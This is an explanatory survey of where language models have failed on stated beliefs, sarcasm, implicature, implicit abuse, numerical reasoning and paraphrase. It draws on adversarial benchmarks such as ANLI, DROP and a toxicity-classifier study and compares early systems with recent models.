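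Nguyen and Salim (2026) found in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* that the wording of the belief also makes a large difference. They tested ten models with downloadable weights on 500 true and 500 false claims, each introduced in 18 ways. A typical prompt had the form "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true.

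The models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones with "I believe", 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 points with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims. Changing "80% confident" to "100% confident" lowered the five largest models' accuracy on false claims by 18 to 48 points.

Nguyen and Salim traced most of this to models answering whether the claim was true instead of the question asked. When they told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". The models could evidently recognise a stated belief but often didn't by default. As in the 2017 failures, the embedded claim affected the answers more than the words around it did, but the older systems had no comparable knowledge of facts to interfere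 with their answers. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

Whether someone holds a belief is a question with a clear answer, but it is harder to test whether a model gives a hedge the right strength, because people disagree about how strong a hedge is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises experiments in which "possible" corresponded to probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People can also read doubt into a neutral verb. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models, the word "thinks" made both models and people more likely to attribute a false belief to a character.

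The models that Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested in *Zero-Shot Belief* still had difficulty attributing claims to the right source. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the company asserts the change and the writer only reports it. The best model, DeepSeek R1, reached an F1 score of 25.3% on claims attributed to someone other than the writer. That score overstates the difficulty of judging degree of belief, because the model also had to match the dataset's exact choice of sources and events. Only 53 of the 326 errors in the researchers' breakdown concerned degree of belief. In these cases, a model typically treated an event as true or probable when the sentence left it open, as with the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple".

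A similar confusion can affect automatic tools for checking language models. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that checked the output of cooperating AI agents. When an agent reported a teammate's error, the judge could count that error as the agent's own false claim, much as the 2017 systems mistook "Many have told me" for the reviewer's own praise.

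Some later models also mistook an action in progress for a completed one. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tested seven fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 sentences such as "The carpenter was building a gazebo", which doesn't imply that the carpenter finished it. Six of the models wrongly concluded that the work was complete in at least 94% of cases.

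Prompting the models to imagine ways the event might be interrupted mostly replaced one blanket answer with another. Llama 3.1 stopped answering that the carpenter had finished, but it also stopped answering that athletes who "were running on the track" had run there. Its accuracy on sentences of the second kind fell from 98% to zero. Without such prompting, larger models did better than smaller ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model always answered that the event had been completed, while the 32-billion-parameter model correctly left the outcome open in 91% of cases.

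## Sarcasm, irony and other non-literal language

In verbal irony, a writer says one thing and means another, often the opposite. *SemEval-2018 Task 3* (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, 2018) illustrates this with the tweet "I feel so blessed to get ocular migraines", which readers recognise as a complaint even though it contains no negation or hedge. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) defines sarcasm as a form of irony that often expresses contempt. Figurative language is the wider category of wording that is not meant literally, including metaphors such as "the plot is a train wreck".

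An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it. If someone asks whether a film is good and hears "The seats were comfortable", they will probably conclude that it isn't. The speaker could cancel the suggestion by adding that the film was good too.

A sentiment classifier that relies on the literal meaning of emotive words tends to mistake sarcastic complaints for praise. Words such as "blessed" and "superb" come mostly from satisfied writers, so the classifier learns to treat them as positive. When a sarcastic writer uses them to complain, more lavish mock praise makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. Readers see the irony in the migraine tweet because they know that migraines are nothing to be grateful for. A model needs to know this too and connect it with the word "blessed".

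Van Hee and colleagues cite a 2014 competition in which sentiment systems reached F1 scores of up to 71 out of 100 on regular tweets, but between 29 and 57 on ironic ones.

### Scare quotes, faint praise and irrelevant praise

Mahler and colleagues, of the Ohio State team, used several edits that reverse a review's sentiment by changing what it implies. The smallest edit added only quotation marks, changing "Russell is terrific as coach Herb Brooks" to "Russell is 'terrific' as coach Herb Brooks", which was labelled negative. The team submitted two sentence pairs with such scare quotes, and both broke all six systems.

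These breaks may have had little to do with sarcasm. Programs that prepare text for a classifier often strip out punctuation. If a system discards quotation marks, the two sentences about Russell become identical, and answering "positive" to both or "negative" to both would break the pair. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, of the Utrecht team, suspected something similar when every system missed the favourable verdict in "Ridiculous, confusing, vaguely noir-ish nonsense. A+".

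Two other Ohio State edits relied on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to give enough information and to be truthful and relevant. When a speaker seems to ignore one of these expectations, listeners look for a reason.

The team cut "I think it's a sweet film" to "I think it's a film". A review is supposed to give an opinion, and the shorter sentence gives almost none, so the reader infers that the reviewer could not truthfully say anything better. Five of the six systems got this sentence wrong. It contains no negative word and little else for a classifier to use.

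The other edit changed "The performances are uniformly superb" to "The marketing was uniformly superb". Praise for the marketing is beside the point in a film review and suggests the reviewer could not honestly praise the film. All six systems got the edited sentence wrong. The same words would be a real compliment in a report on an advertising campaign, so a model also has to take the kind of text into account.

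The team also reversed the order of clauses around "but", since the second clause usually carries the writer's main point. One reviewer approved of a film's sentiments but complained that the execution "never quite filled me with holiday cheer". The team moved the complaint first and the approval last and labelled the result positive, and four of the six systems misread it. Reversing "Big on slogans, but low on personality" fooled none of the systems. The team labelled both versions negative, so this result is as weak a proof of understanding as the systems' successes on the negation pairs whose labels stayed the same.

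The Utrecht team, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, turned the complaint "More of the same..." into a request by adding "please": "More of the same, please!" Many of the systems did poorly on the second version, though the team gives no exact count.

Mahler and colleagues sorted their edits into four categories: syntax and word structure, semantics, pragmatics, and world knowledge. The pragmatic edits, which include all of the Ohio State examples above, had the highest break rate, and the world-knowledge edits had the lowest. This ranking is only suggestive, because the team ran no significance tests on its 99 pairs, only two of which used scare quotes. The team also tested every system on the same sentences, so six failures on one pair are not six independent results. The break rate for pragmatic edits also covers phenomena other than sarcasm.

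### Abuse without abusive words

A toxicity classifier that relies on insulting words has a similar weakness, because people can be insulting without using them. Dinan and colleagues compared two sets of 100 offensive messages. One set came from workers who had no model to fool, and the other came from the first round in which workers tried to fool the classifier. Annotators did not know which set a message came from.

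| Property | Ordinary messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs world knowledge | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

With 100 messages in each group, only the disappearance of profanity is clearly too large to be due to chance. The rise in negation is borderline. The increases in sarcasm (from three messages to six) and figurative language could easily be due to chance.

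Word counts over the full collections support the findings on profanity and negation. Obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary messages, 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round and 1.2% of those from the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages, 5.8% of the first round and 9.8% of the third. Sarcasm and metaphor can't be found with a word list, so the evidence for them comes only from the 200 annotated messages.

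The annotation also leaves many of the breaks unexplained. At most 67 of the 100 adversarial messages had any of these properties, even if none had more than one, so at least 33 must have fooled the classifier in some other way.

One figurative message used the image of snakes hiding in the grass, which contains no offensive word. Implicature was especially useful in the final round, where workers replied to part of a conversation. In one conversation, a speaker was asked about cooking and said they preferred reading. The worker's reply, that "reading the menu" doesn't count, is insulting only because of what came before it.

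Workers found it easier to fool the classifiers once they had a conversation to reply to. Their average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, as the classifiers improved. It rose to 2.89 in the conversation round, even though the workers faced the classifier trained on all three earlier rounds.

Adding the earlier turns of a conversation to the input helped some classifiers and hurt others. A BERT model's F1 score for offensive messages rose from 59.0 to 66.4 when its input included the earlier turns, marked off from the reply. The score of a simpler model, fastText, fell from 37.1 to 23.6. fastText averages the representations of all the words, so it cannot treat the earlier turns as context for the reply.

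### What retraining changed

After each round, Dinan and colleagues trained a new classifier on the original Wikipedia comments and all the adversarial messages collected so far. They also trained a comparison model on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. The table gives F1 scores for detecting offensive messages. The three adversarial columns are for classifiers trained on one, two and three rounds of adversarial messages.

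| Test set | Original | Ordinary, 3 rounds | Adversarial, 1 | Adversarial, 2 | Adversarial, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| All adversarial rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

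The zeros follow from the rule that a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. Those two classifiers therefore detect none of the offensive messages in that round's test set, which gives them an F1 of zero. By round 3, people no longer had to fool the classifier trained on a single round, and its score of 32.1 means it caught some messages its successor had missed.

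The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on three rounds of messages, because the workers who wrote these tests were not trying to fool either one. The adversarially trained model scored 67.6 on the adversarial messages and the model trained on ordinary messages scored 41.8, so adversarial training helped against further messages of that kind.

The classifier trained on three adversarial rounds also produced more false alarms. About 29% of the Wikipedia comments it flagged as offensive were labeled safe, compared with about 15% for the original classifier.

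Dinan and colleagues did not score each kind of language separately, so the improvement is not evidence that the classifier learned to recognise sarcasm. If 6% of the first round was sarcastic, as in the annotated sample, only about 50 of the 800 or so training messages from that round were sarcastic. The safe messages were friendly small talk, so the tests probably contained little harmless irony that an overcautious classifier might wrongly flag. HateCheck, a later test suite, includes harmless messages to check for this kind of error.

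### Who decides that a text is sarcastic

In the sentiment contest and the dialogue study, the person who wrote a sentence also chose its label, so the label records what the writer intended. Readers may interpret the sentence differently. Researchers who build sarcasm datasets have had to decide whose judgement to use.

For the SemEval-2018 irony competition, Van Hee and colleagues collected 3,000 tweets with the hashtags #irony, #sarcasm and #not. Three linguistics students divided the tweets between them and labelled each one. On a sample of 100 tweets, agreement between annotators was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa. The students labelled 604 of the 3,000 as not ironic, a category that also covered tweets with too little context for them to be sure.

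Some of the hashtags had nothing to do with irony, as in "Had no sleep and have got school now #not happy". But some of the 604 writers may have meant their tweets ironically, in which case the students overruled them.

Before the competition, the organisers removed the hashtags and added non-ironic tweets from the same users. They also dropped test tweets whose irony was unclear without more context. The best of the 43 teams reached an F1 score of 70.5. Labelling every tweet ironic would have scored about 57, because 40% of the test tweets were ironic.

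The systems did best on irony that came from a visible clash, as in "I love waking up with migraines". The top score for this type was 69.7. No team scored above 46.0 on situational irony, such as an event technology session with internet problems, and the highest score on other verbal irony was 23.3.

Oprea and Magdy let writers decide whether their own tweets were sarcastic. They asked Twitter users to provide one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones. For each sarcastic tweet, users also had to explain the sarcasm and rephrase the message without it. A linguist checked the answers, which left 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones.

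Three readers then labelled each of the 459 test tweets, and the researchers took the majority label. The readers missed 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets that their writers meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets the readers labelled sarcastic, 50 (45%) were not meant that way. Agreement between pairs of readers was only 0.36 to 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

Some of the missing clues were outside the text. In one tweet, a user thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing and added, "You did not disappoint!" The tweet reads as sincere, but the user explained that the author had berated them at the event.

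The readers scored 61.6 on F1 against the writers' labels, and the best model scored 36.4. Models of this kind had scored as high as 87.4 on older datasets, which Oprea and Magdy suggest may be biased or contain mostly obvious sarcasm. Fewer than a fifth of the iSarcasm test tweets are sarcastic, which also lowers F1, even for a model that is equally good at telling sarcastic tweets from others. The best model's score is still poor, since a program that called every tweet sarcastic would score about 32.

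Combining datasets can make a system perform worse because the two kinds of label are so different. *UTNLP at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022) describes a system for detecting intended sarcasm that got worse with every additional dataset its developers tried. They blamed differences in how the data had been gathered and labelled. In the 2018 competition, the best system with extra training data scored ten points lower than the best one without it.

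Agreement between annotators also depends on which texts researchers keep. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), which introduces a Yorùbá sarcasm dataset, lists kappa scores of 0.56 to 0.67 from earlier studies of English. One English study reached 0.81, but only on a subset of texts that the annotators were highly confident about.

These findings weaken some claims that a model failed. When a system treats "Russell is 'terrific'" as praise, it misses the meaning its writers intended. Some readers might also take the sentence as praise, since quotation marks can show that a word comes from another critic. The Ohio State team tried to make its sentences sound like real reviews but had no way of checking whether they did. The evidence for a failure is stronger when readers reliably get the answer right from the same text, with no more context than the model has.

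Whether to use the writer's label or the readers' should depend on the system's purpose. Oprea and Magdy point out that measuring opinions requires knowing what the writer meant, while hate-speech detection should also account for how different audiences might take a message. Labelling a sincere remark as contemptuous because many people read it that way may therefore be an error when measuring opinions but a correct warning when detecting hate speech.

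### Sarcasm in recent language models

Early chatbots were not especially good at sarcasm. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) reports that a 2023 version of GPT-4 was about 70% accurate at detecting sarcasm in political comments from Reddit without training on the task. Most of the simpler models trained for this dataset did better.

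Reddit comments are an imperfect test because their labels come from writers who end sarcastic comments with "/s". *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that many of these comments make sense only with the image or article that accompanied them. A model may misjudge such a comment only because it lacked that information.

More recent models do far better on sarcasm that is clear from the text, but they can still miss it when it is less obvious. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 inexpensive models on 1,000 artificial posts about academic research. In one post, the writer is "deeply impressed" by a study that found a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point exam. Only 11 models recognised the sarcasm, and the others labelled the post sincere praise.

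Half of the posts were sarcastic ones that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had misclassified. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all of them and GPT-5 Mini recognised 99%, but Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised only 4%. In the other half, sarcasm also separated strong models from weak ones most clearly. On average, models recognised 52% of the sarcastic posts and at least 93% of every other type.

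The near-perfect scores apply only to fairly clear cases. Two language models wrote the posts, and Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. This removed the ambiguous posts on which the iSarcasm readers would probably have disagreed. Haman then checked every label, but did not measure how well other people would label the posts. Haman also cites *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that both people and models label sarcasm unreliably.

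### Implicature in recent language models

Tests of implicature include human baselines, and models still fall short of them. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, asked models whether a remark suggested a particular conclusion. In one telephone conversation, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speaker plays golf near home.

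On short invented exchanges, the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, recognised 81% of the implicatures and people recognised 91%. On real telephone conversations, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60% and people scored 78%. All the other models did worse than chance. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only 50 conversations, and people rated how likely the conclusion was while models answered true or false.

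Models matched people on a more predictable kind of implicature, in which "some" suggests "not all". But two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, still got every such item right when the researchers hid the sentence. A perfect score on these items may therefore reflect what a model already assumes about the world rather than how it interprets the speaker. The golf example is harder to guess from such assumptions.

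The models also had trouble when the speaker took the suggestion back, as when the golf speaker adds that the house is taking up time. On the telephone conversations, people recognised both the implicature and its cancellation 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the best model, Qwen 3 32B Thinking.

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, tested how well models and people infer what a question implies. For example, a timid guest beside an open window who says "Don't you feel cold?" may be asking someone to close it. On 400 difficult items with five possible answers each, o3 was right 67% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%, while people averaged 88%. The selection of items favoured people, because Arai and Ren kept only those on which at least four of five annotators agreed.

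Some errors in this test were the reverse of those in 2017, in that the models interpreted remarks as criticism when they weren't. In one scene, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

### Implicit abuse in recent research

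Hate speech without openly hateful words also remains difficult to detect. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes models as fairly good at flagging explicit hate but much weaker when irony, euphemism or coded language conceals it. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that even GPT-4o often misinterpreted hateful metaphors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so that finding is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

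*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) gives examples of comments that a hate-speech detector is likely to misclassify if it checks only for offensive words. One Chinese comment uses crude language to admire a gamer's skill and is not hateful. Another appears to compliment someone's skilful movements, but a reader who recognises its reference to slavery can see that it is racist.

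## Numbers and arithmetic

Breaks that depend on numbers tend to have clearer labels than those in the previous section, because readers rarely disagree about whether 63 is less than 60, while they may disagree about whether a tweet is sarcastic.

The quizbowl clues that Wallace and colleagues collected included one for the number that is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae. The answer is 450. The training questions included a clue about the 300 Spartans who died there, but the model answered "Battle of Thermopylae", which is the right event but not a number.

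Neither of the systems that the quizbowl writers attacked could add numbers. Even the recurrent network could only choose from a fixed list of answers. Few writers exploited this weakness. In a sample of 100 questions, 5 needed a calculation or a step of logic, while 38 relied on paraphrase.

The crowdworkers who wrote ANLI used numbers much more often, mostly for dates and ages. Many of their passages were the opening lines of Wikipedia articles, which tend to give dates of birth, death or release. One passage described *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The worker wrote that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, which was true in 2019, but the model answered "contradiction". To get this right, a reader has to know the current year, do two subtractions and notice that the title belongs to two films.

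### The skills involved

A model can have some numerical skills without having others. These ANLI examples come from the analysis by Williams and colleagues.

| Skill | Passage | Hypothesis | Correct label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | A sports shooter was born on 23 May 1978 | She was born on May 23rd | Entailment | Neutral |
| Comparing sizes | John Fox is 63 | He is under 60 | Contradiction | Entailment |
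| Counting | Mark Leiter and Jonathan Spector founded an institute | Two men founded it | Entailment | Neutral |
| Arithmetic | A cricketer was born in 1794 and died in 1878 | He died before his fifth birthday | Contradiction | Neutral |

Quantifiers such as "more than" and "less than" require a further skill because they give a limit instead of an exact value. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, it follows that he has less than 750 pounds, even though the numbers differ.

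Counting was the hardest of the numerical categories for the models that Williams and colleagues tested, followed by ordinals such as "first" and "fourth". Both were rare in the data. The researchers also suggest that learning "one" and "two" may not help a model with "first" and "second", because the words look nothing alike.

### Why the older models failed

Many models of the period stored a separate list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, for each word in a fixed vocabulary. They treated "1794" as one more word, with no built-in connection to "1795". A model could learn something about a numeral from the words that appeared around it, but only if the numeral was common enough. Many numerals were missing from the vocabulary. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested two widely used sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, but had to leave out decimals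 because neither vocabulary contained them.

Training also did little to make models learn about numbers. Naik and colleagues found that most of the MultiNLI development pairs involved no quantities. Numerical reasoning accounted for only 4% of the errors they examined, so a model that ignored numbers, like one that ignored negation, lost little accuracy. In one of those errors, the premise was that a legal aid body in Ohio would receive a $200,000 grant, and the model accepted the hypothesis that a similar body in Missouri would receive $900,000.

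To test numerical reasoning directly, Naik and colleagues paired sentences from algebra problems with versions in which they had changed a number, added "more than" or "less than", or done both. The models had to compare quantities but did not have to solve the original problems. Three people checked 100 of the pairs, and at least two of the three judged each of 98 pairs to be trivial for a person. All six models scored between 21.2% and 31.3%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

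Scores below chance suggest the models were following a misleading rule. The two sentences in each pair shared almost all their words, and the models tended to label such pairs as entailment. This mistake accounted for 78% of the 4,337 errors that the best and worst models had in common. In most of the remaining errors, the models labelled correct statements containing "more than" or "less than" as contradictions. Naik and colleagues suggest the models had learned this from MultiNLI, whose crowdworkers often used these phrases to write contradictions.

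### DROP: questions that need a calculation

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of them summaries of American football games. Crowdworkers could submit a question only if a model called BiDAF failed to answer it. In one passage, a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. The worker asked how much higher the price was than the estimate, and BiDAF answered "$16.3 million".

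BiDAF could not have given the right answer, $4.3 million, because it could only copy words from the passage. The version of BERT the researchers tested had the same limitation, and 45% of the training questions had answers that did not appear in the passage. BERT scored 32.7 on F1, compared with 96.4 for the researchers themselves. It gave exactly the right answer to 64.6% of questions whose answer was a single piece of text, but to only 14.5% of those whose answer was a number. Much of BERT's failure on numbers therefore came from being limited to copying, so the failure is weak evidence about what BERT understood.

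Dua and colleagues built a model called NAQANet that could also copy words from the question, count up to nine, and add or subtract. For arithmetic, it assigned each number in the passage a plus sign, a minus sign or a zero, and an ordinary program added up the result. In the painting example, it would need to assign a plus to $16.3 million and a minus to $12 million.

NAQANet scored 47.0 on F1 and got 44.0% of the numerical answers exactly right. Most of the improvement came from addition and subtraction, which alone raised the underlying model's score on the development questions from 30.4 to 45.7. With all three abilities, the model scored 49.2.

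NAQANet never made a mistake in calculating a sum, but its neural network could choose the wrong numbers or signs. Asked what year a 15-year war that began in 1683 had ended, it answered 1668 because it had subtracted the 15 years. Of 100 errors that the researchers examined, 51 involved arithmetic and 30 involved counting.

### What models knew about the size of numbers

NAQANet could subtract correctly without determining which number was larger. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a passage that dates one Super Bowl to 1997 and a later one to 2003. To calculate the number of years between them, the model can choose the plus and minus signs from the surrounding words alone. A question about the longest field goal is a better test of whether a model can compare sizes, because the model has to find the largest distance.

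NAQANet did surprisingly well on comparison questions. It scored 89.0 when asked which of two things was larger, longer or the like, and 67.7 when asked about the largest or smallest item, compared with 49.2 on the whole development set.

The researchers then changed the numbers in the passages but kept their order of size, so the longest field goal was still the longest. Adding the same number between 1 and 20 to every figure in a passage lowered NAQANet's score on questions about the largest or smallest value by 3.6 points. Adding a number between 21 and 100 lowered it by 27.3 points, and multiplying by a number between 11 and 100 lowered it by 35.7 points. NAQANet could compare numbers of the sizes it had seen in training, but had not learned a method that worked for larger ones.

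To find out where this ability came from, the researchers trained a small network to pick the largest of five numbers using only the embeddings. The numbers in each list were close together, so the task required fine distinctions. In the main tests, the network trained on 80% of the numbers in a range and had to compare numbers from the remaining 20%. In a harder test, it trained on numbers up to 150 and had to compare numbers from 151 to 200.

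| Embedding | 0 to 99 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 9,999 | 151 to 200, after training on 0 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 16% | 23% | 21% | 15% |
| word2vec | 90% | 78% | 71% | 11% |
| GloVe | 90% | 78% | 72% | 21% |
| BERT | 95% | 62% | 52% | 14% |
| ELMo | 98% | 88% | 76% | 38% |
| Character network, untrained | 97% | 87% | 84% | 41% |
| Character network, trained on the task | 97% | 93% | 88% | 73% |

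word2vec and GloVe have no access to the digits inside a numeral, so they must have picked up information about its size from the text around it. This information was useful only within the range the small network had trained on. Above 150, its accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing.

BERT did worse than word2vec and GloVe on the larger ranges, even though it was more advanced. BERT breaks rare words into pieces, and the researchers suspected that it split numbers of similar size in very different ways. ELMo, another pretrained model, reads words character by character and so can use every digit.

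The untrained character network came within a point of ELMo on the two smaller ranges and did better than ELMo on the largest range and on numbers above 150. Much of the success of the character-based embeddings may therefore come from preserving the digits, which the small network could then learn to compare, rather than from any knowledge of numbers gained in pretraining. The test also measures what information an embedding contains, which a full model might not use.

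The researchers widened the range of numbers in NAQANet's training data by adding copies of the training passages with altered numbers. This doubled the model's score on questions about the largest or smallest value when the numbers were much bigger.

### EQUATE: numbers in ordinary sentences

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) combined five sets of inference pairs involving numbers. Three came from real text. The other two, the numerical stress test and a set based on arithmetic word problems, were artificial. In one pair from real text, a candidate has 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted, and the hypothesis is that he fails to reach 50%. A reader has to see that the uncounted votes are too few to bring him to 50%.

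The researchers tested nine published models trained on MultiNLI. On average, the models did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. For comparison, the researchers built Q-REAS, a rule-based system. It extracted each quantity with its unit, discarded pairs of quantities that should not be compared, and searched for an equation that would justify the number in the hypothesis. For example, if someone has three apples and gives one away, Q-REAS can justify "two apples" by subtracting.

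The table gives accuracy for Q-REAS and the two pretrained models, BERT and OpenAI's original GPT.

| Test set | Most common answer | GPT | BERT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older inference pairs | 57.8% | 68.1% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| News | 50.7% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 61.1% |
| Reddit economics headlines | 58.4% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| Numerical stress test | 33.3% | 36.4% | 36.9% | 63.3% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.2% | 71.5% |

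The pretrained models did best on news, where the wording matters as much as the numbers. Q-REAS did best on the artificial sets but had trouble with language. In one kind of pair it could not handle, two people are injured in an attack in the premise, and two people carry out the attack in the hypothesis. The numbers and units match, but they describe different people. Another pair required working out that suspects aged 16 and 17 are "two teen suspects".

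Ravichander and colleagues tested whether GPT was using the numbers in the news pairs by changing a number in each of 218 hypotheses that had followed from their premises. For instance, they changed the death toll of a crash from 79 to 80. GPT's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 51.2%, while Q-REAS's rose from 75.4% to 98.1%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT relied on wording rather than numbers.

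But GPT's answers suggest that it often reacted to the changed number, although it did not reliably recognise a contradiction. "Neutral" answers made up 42.7% of its errors on the altered pairs. By that count, it still answered "entailment" for only about 28% of those pairs, compared with about 72% of the originals.

### Pretraining and adversarial data

Scores on the numerical stress test rose sharply in about two years. The table combines results from Nie and colleagues with those from Ravichander and colleagues. Besides MultiNLI, the later models trained on SNLI (an earlier set of inference pairs about photo captions) and FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia).

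| Model | Trained for inference on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent, an older recurrent network | MultiNLI | 28.8% |
| GPT | MultiNLI | 36.4% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 36.9% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI, SNLI, FEVER | 62.1% |
| BERT | MultiNLI, SNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI, SNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 80.6% |
| XLNet, another pretrained model | MultiNLI, SNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 85.4% |

Adding the adversarial dataset ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on the numerical test from 62.1% to 80.6%. It barely helped on the negation test, perhaps because that test, unlike the numerical one, only requires a model to ignore an irrelevant phrase.

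RoBERTa without ANLI scored 33.3 points higher than InferSent, but pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because RoBERTa was also a larger network and was trained on more inference data. GPT and BERT were pretrained too, yet when trained only on MultiNLI they scored only 8 points higher than InferSent. The choice of pretrained model still mattered, since RoBERTa scored about 15 points higher than BERT when both were trained on the same inference data, including ANLI.

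None of these scores measures arithmetic. A model can get every item in the stress test right by comparing numbers and understanding "more than" and "less than".

### Did models learn numbers between rounds?

Williams and colleagues found that numbers played a part in 40.8% of the ANLI development pairs in A1, 38.5% in A2 and 20.3% in A3. They suggest that the small fall in A2 may have occurred because each new model learned from the previous round's numerical examples, so workers found it harder to fool with numbers and turned to other methods.

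The larger fall in A3 may also be due to the new kinds of text used in that round. Across all rounds, numbers mattered in 39.7% of the Wikipedia pairs, but in 17.2% of the news pairs, 10.5% of those from how-to guides and 3.5% of those from fiction. A worker given a story with no dates or quantities has little opportunity to write a numerical hypothesis.

The change of source texts accounts for nearly all of the fall. In the published figures, Wikipedia supplied all 1,000 development pairs in each of A1 and A2, but only 200 of the 1,200 in A3. Overall, 39.7% of the Wikipedia pairs, or about 873, were numerical, and 793 of those were in A1 and A2. That leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia pairs in A3, or 40%, almost the same share as in A1. The dip in A2 is small enough to be due to chance.

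Models may still have improved at handling numbers, because these percentages describe only the hypotheses that fooled a model. Nie and colleagues report that the share of hypotheses that became verified breaks fell from 18.3% in A1 to 8.1% in A2 and, for the Wikipedia passages, 6.9% in A3. Multiplying these rates by the numerical shares gives a rough estimate of 7.5 numerical breaks per 100 hypotheses in A1, 3.1 in A2 and 2.8 on Wikipedia in A3. Numerical breaks became much rarer, but other breaks declined at about the same rate. The biggest drop, from A1 to A2, came when RoBERTa replaced BERT and A1 was added to the training data, so the counts cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

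Training on the earlier rounds seems to have helped with numbers in particular. Williams and colleagues measured the average probability that the RoBERTa model from A3, which had trained on A1 and A2, gave to the correct label for pairs from A2. The average was 0.50 for numerical pairs, higher than for any other type of inference.

### Numbers in later systems

The strongest language models of late 2026 can do advanced mathematics, so the scores from 2018 and 2019 are a poor guide to their abilities. Many can also write and run a short program to do a calculation, which resembles the way NAQANet separated choosing a calculation from carrying it out.

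Researchers have continued to study how well embeddings represent numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) examines newer models that produce one embedding for a whole sentence or paragraph, including models built on Qwen and Mistral. Search systems use such embeddings to find relevant passages for a language model to read. If an embedding blurs the difference between a 2% and a 20% rise in sales, the search may return the wrong passage, and the language model may give a wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

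## Paraphrase: the same meaning in different words

If a model answers a question correctly but gets a paraphrase of it wrong, the error probably comes from the change in wording rather than a missing fact.

Paraphrase was the most common device in the quizbowl collection, used in 38 of the 100 questions that Wallace and colleagues sampled. Clues that were new to the models came next, in 26. A question could use several devices, and the sample is too small to rank the leading ones with certainty.

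### How word matching loses a known fact

The information retrieval system that the quizbowl writers attacked uses Elasticsearch, a search engine that keeps an index of which stored texts contain each word. It looks up the words of a question, then scores and ranks the texts that contain them. Rare words count for more than common ones because they narrow the search further.

One rare word can be enough for a system to answer a question. "Martensite" appeared only in quizbowl questions about steel, so a system could answer "steel" whenever it found that word, without using the rest of the sentence.

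The index is vulnerable to paraphrase because it stores words, not meanings. "Taking of one's own life" and "self-inflicted method of death" share only the word "of", so a question using the second phrase barely raises the score of a text containing the first. The recurrent network also failed on this paraphrase. It had learned to answer "suicide" to the first phrase but answered "Arthur Miller" to the second.

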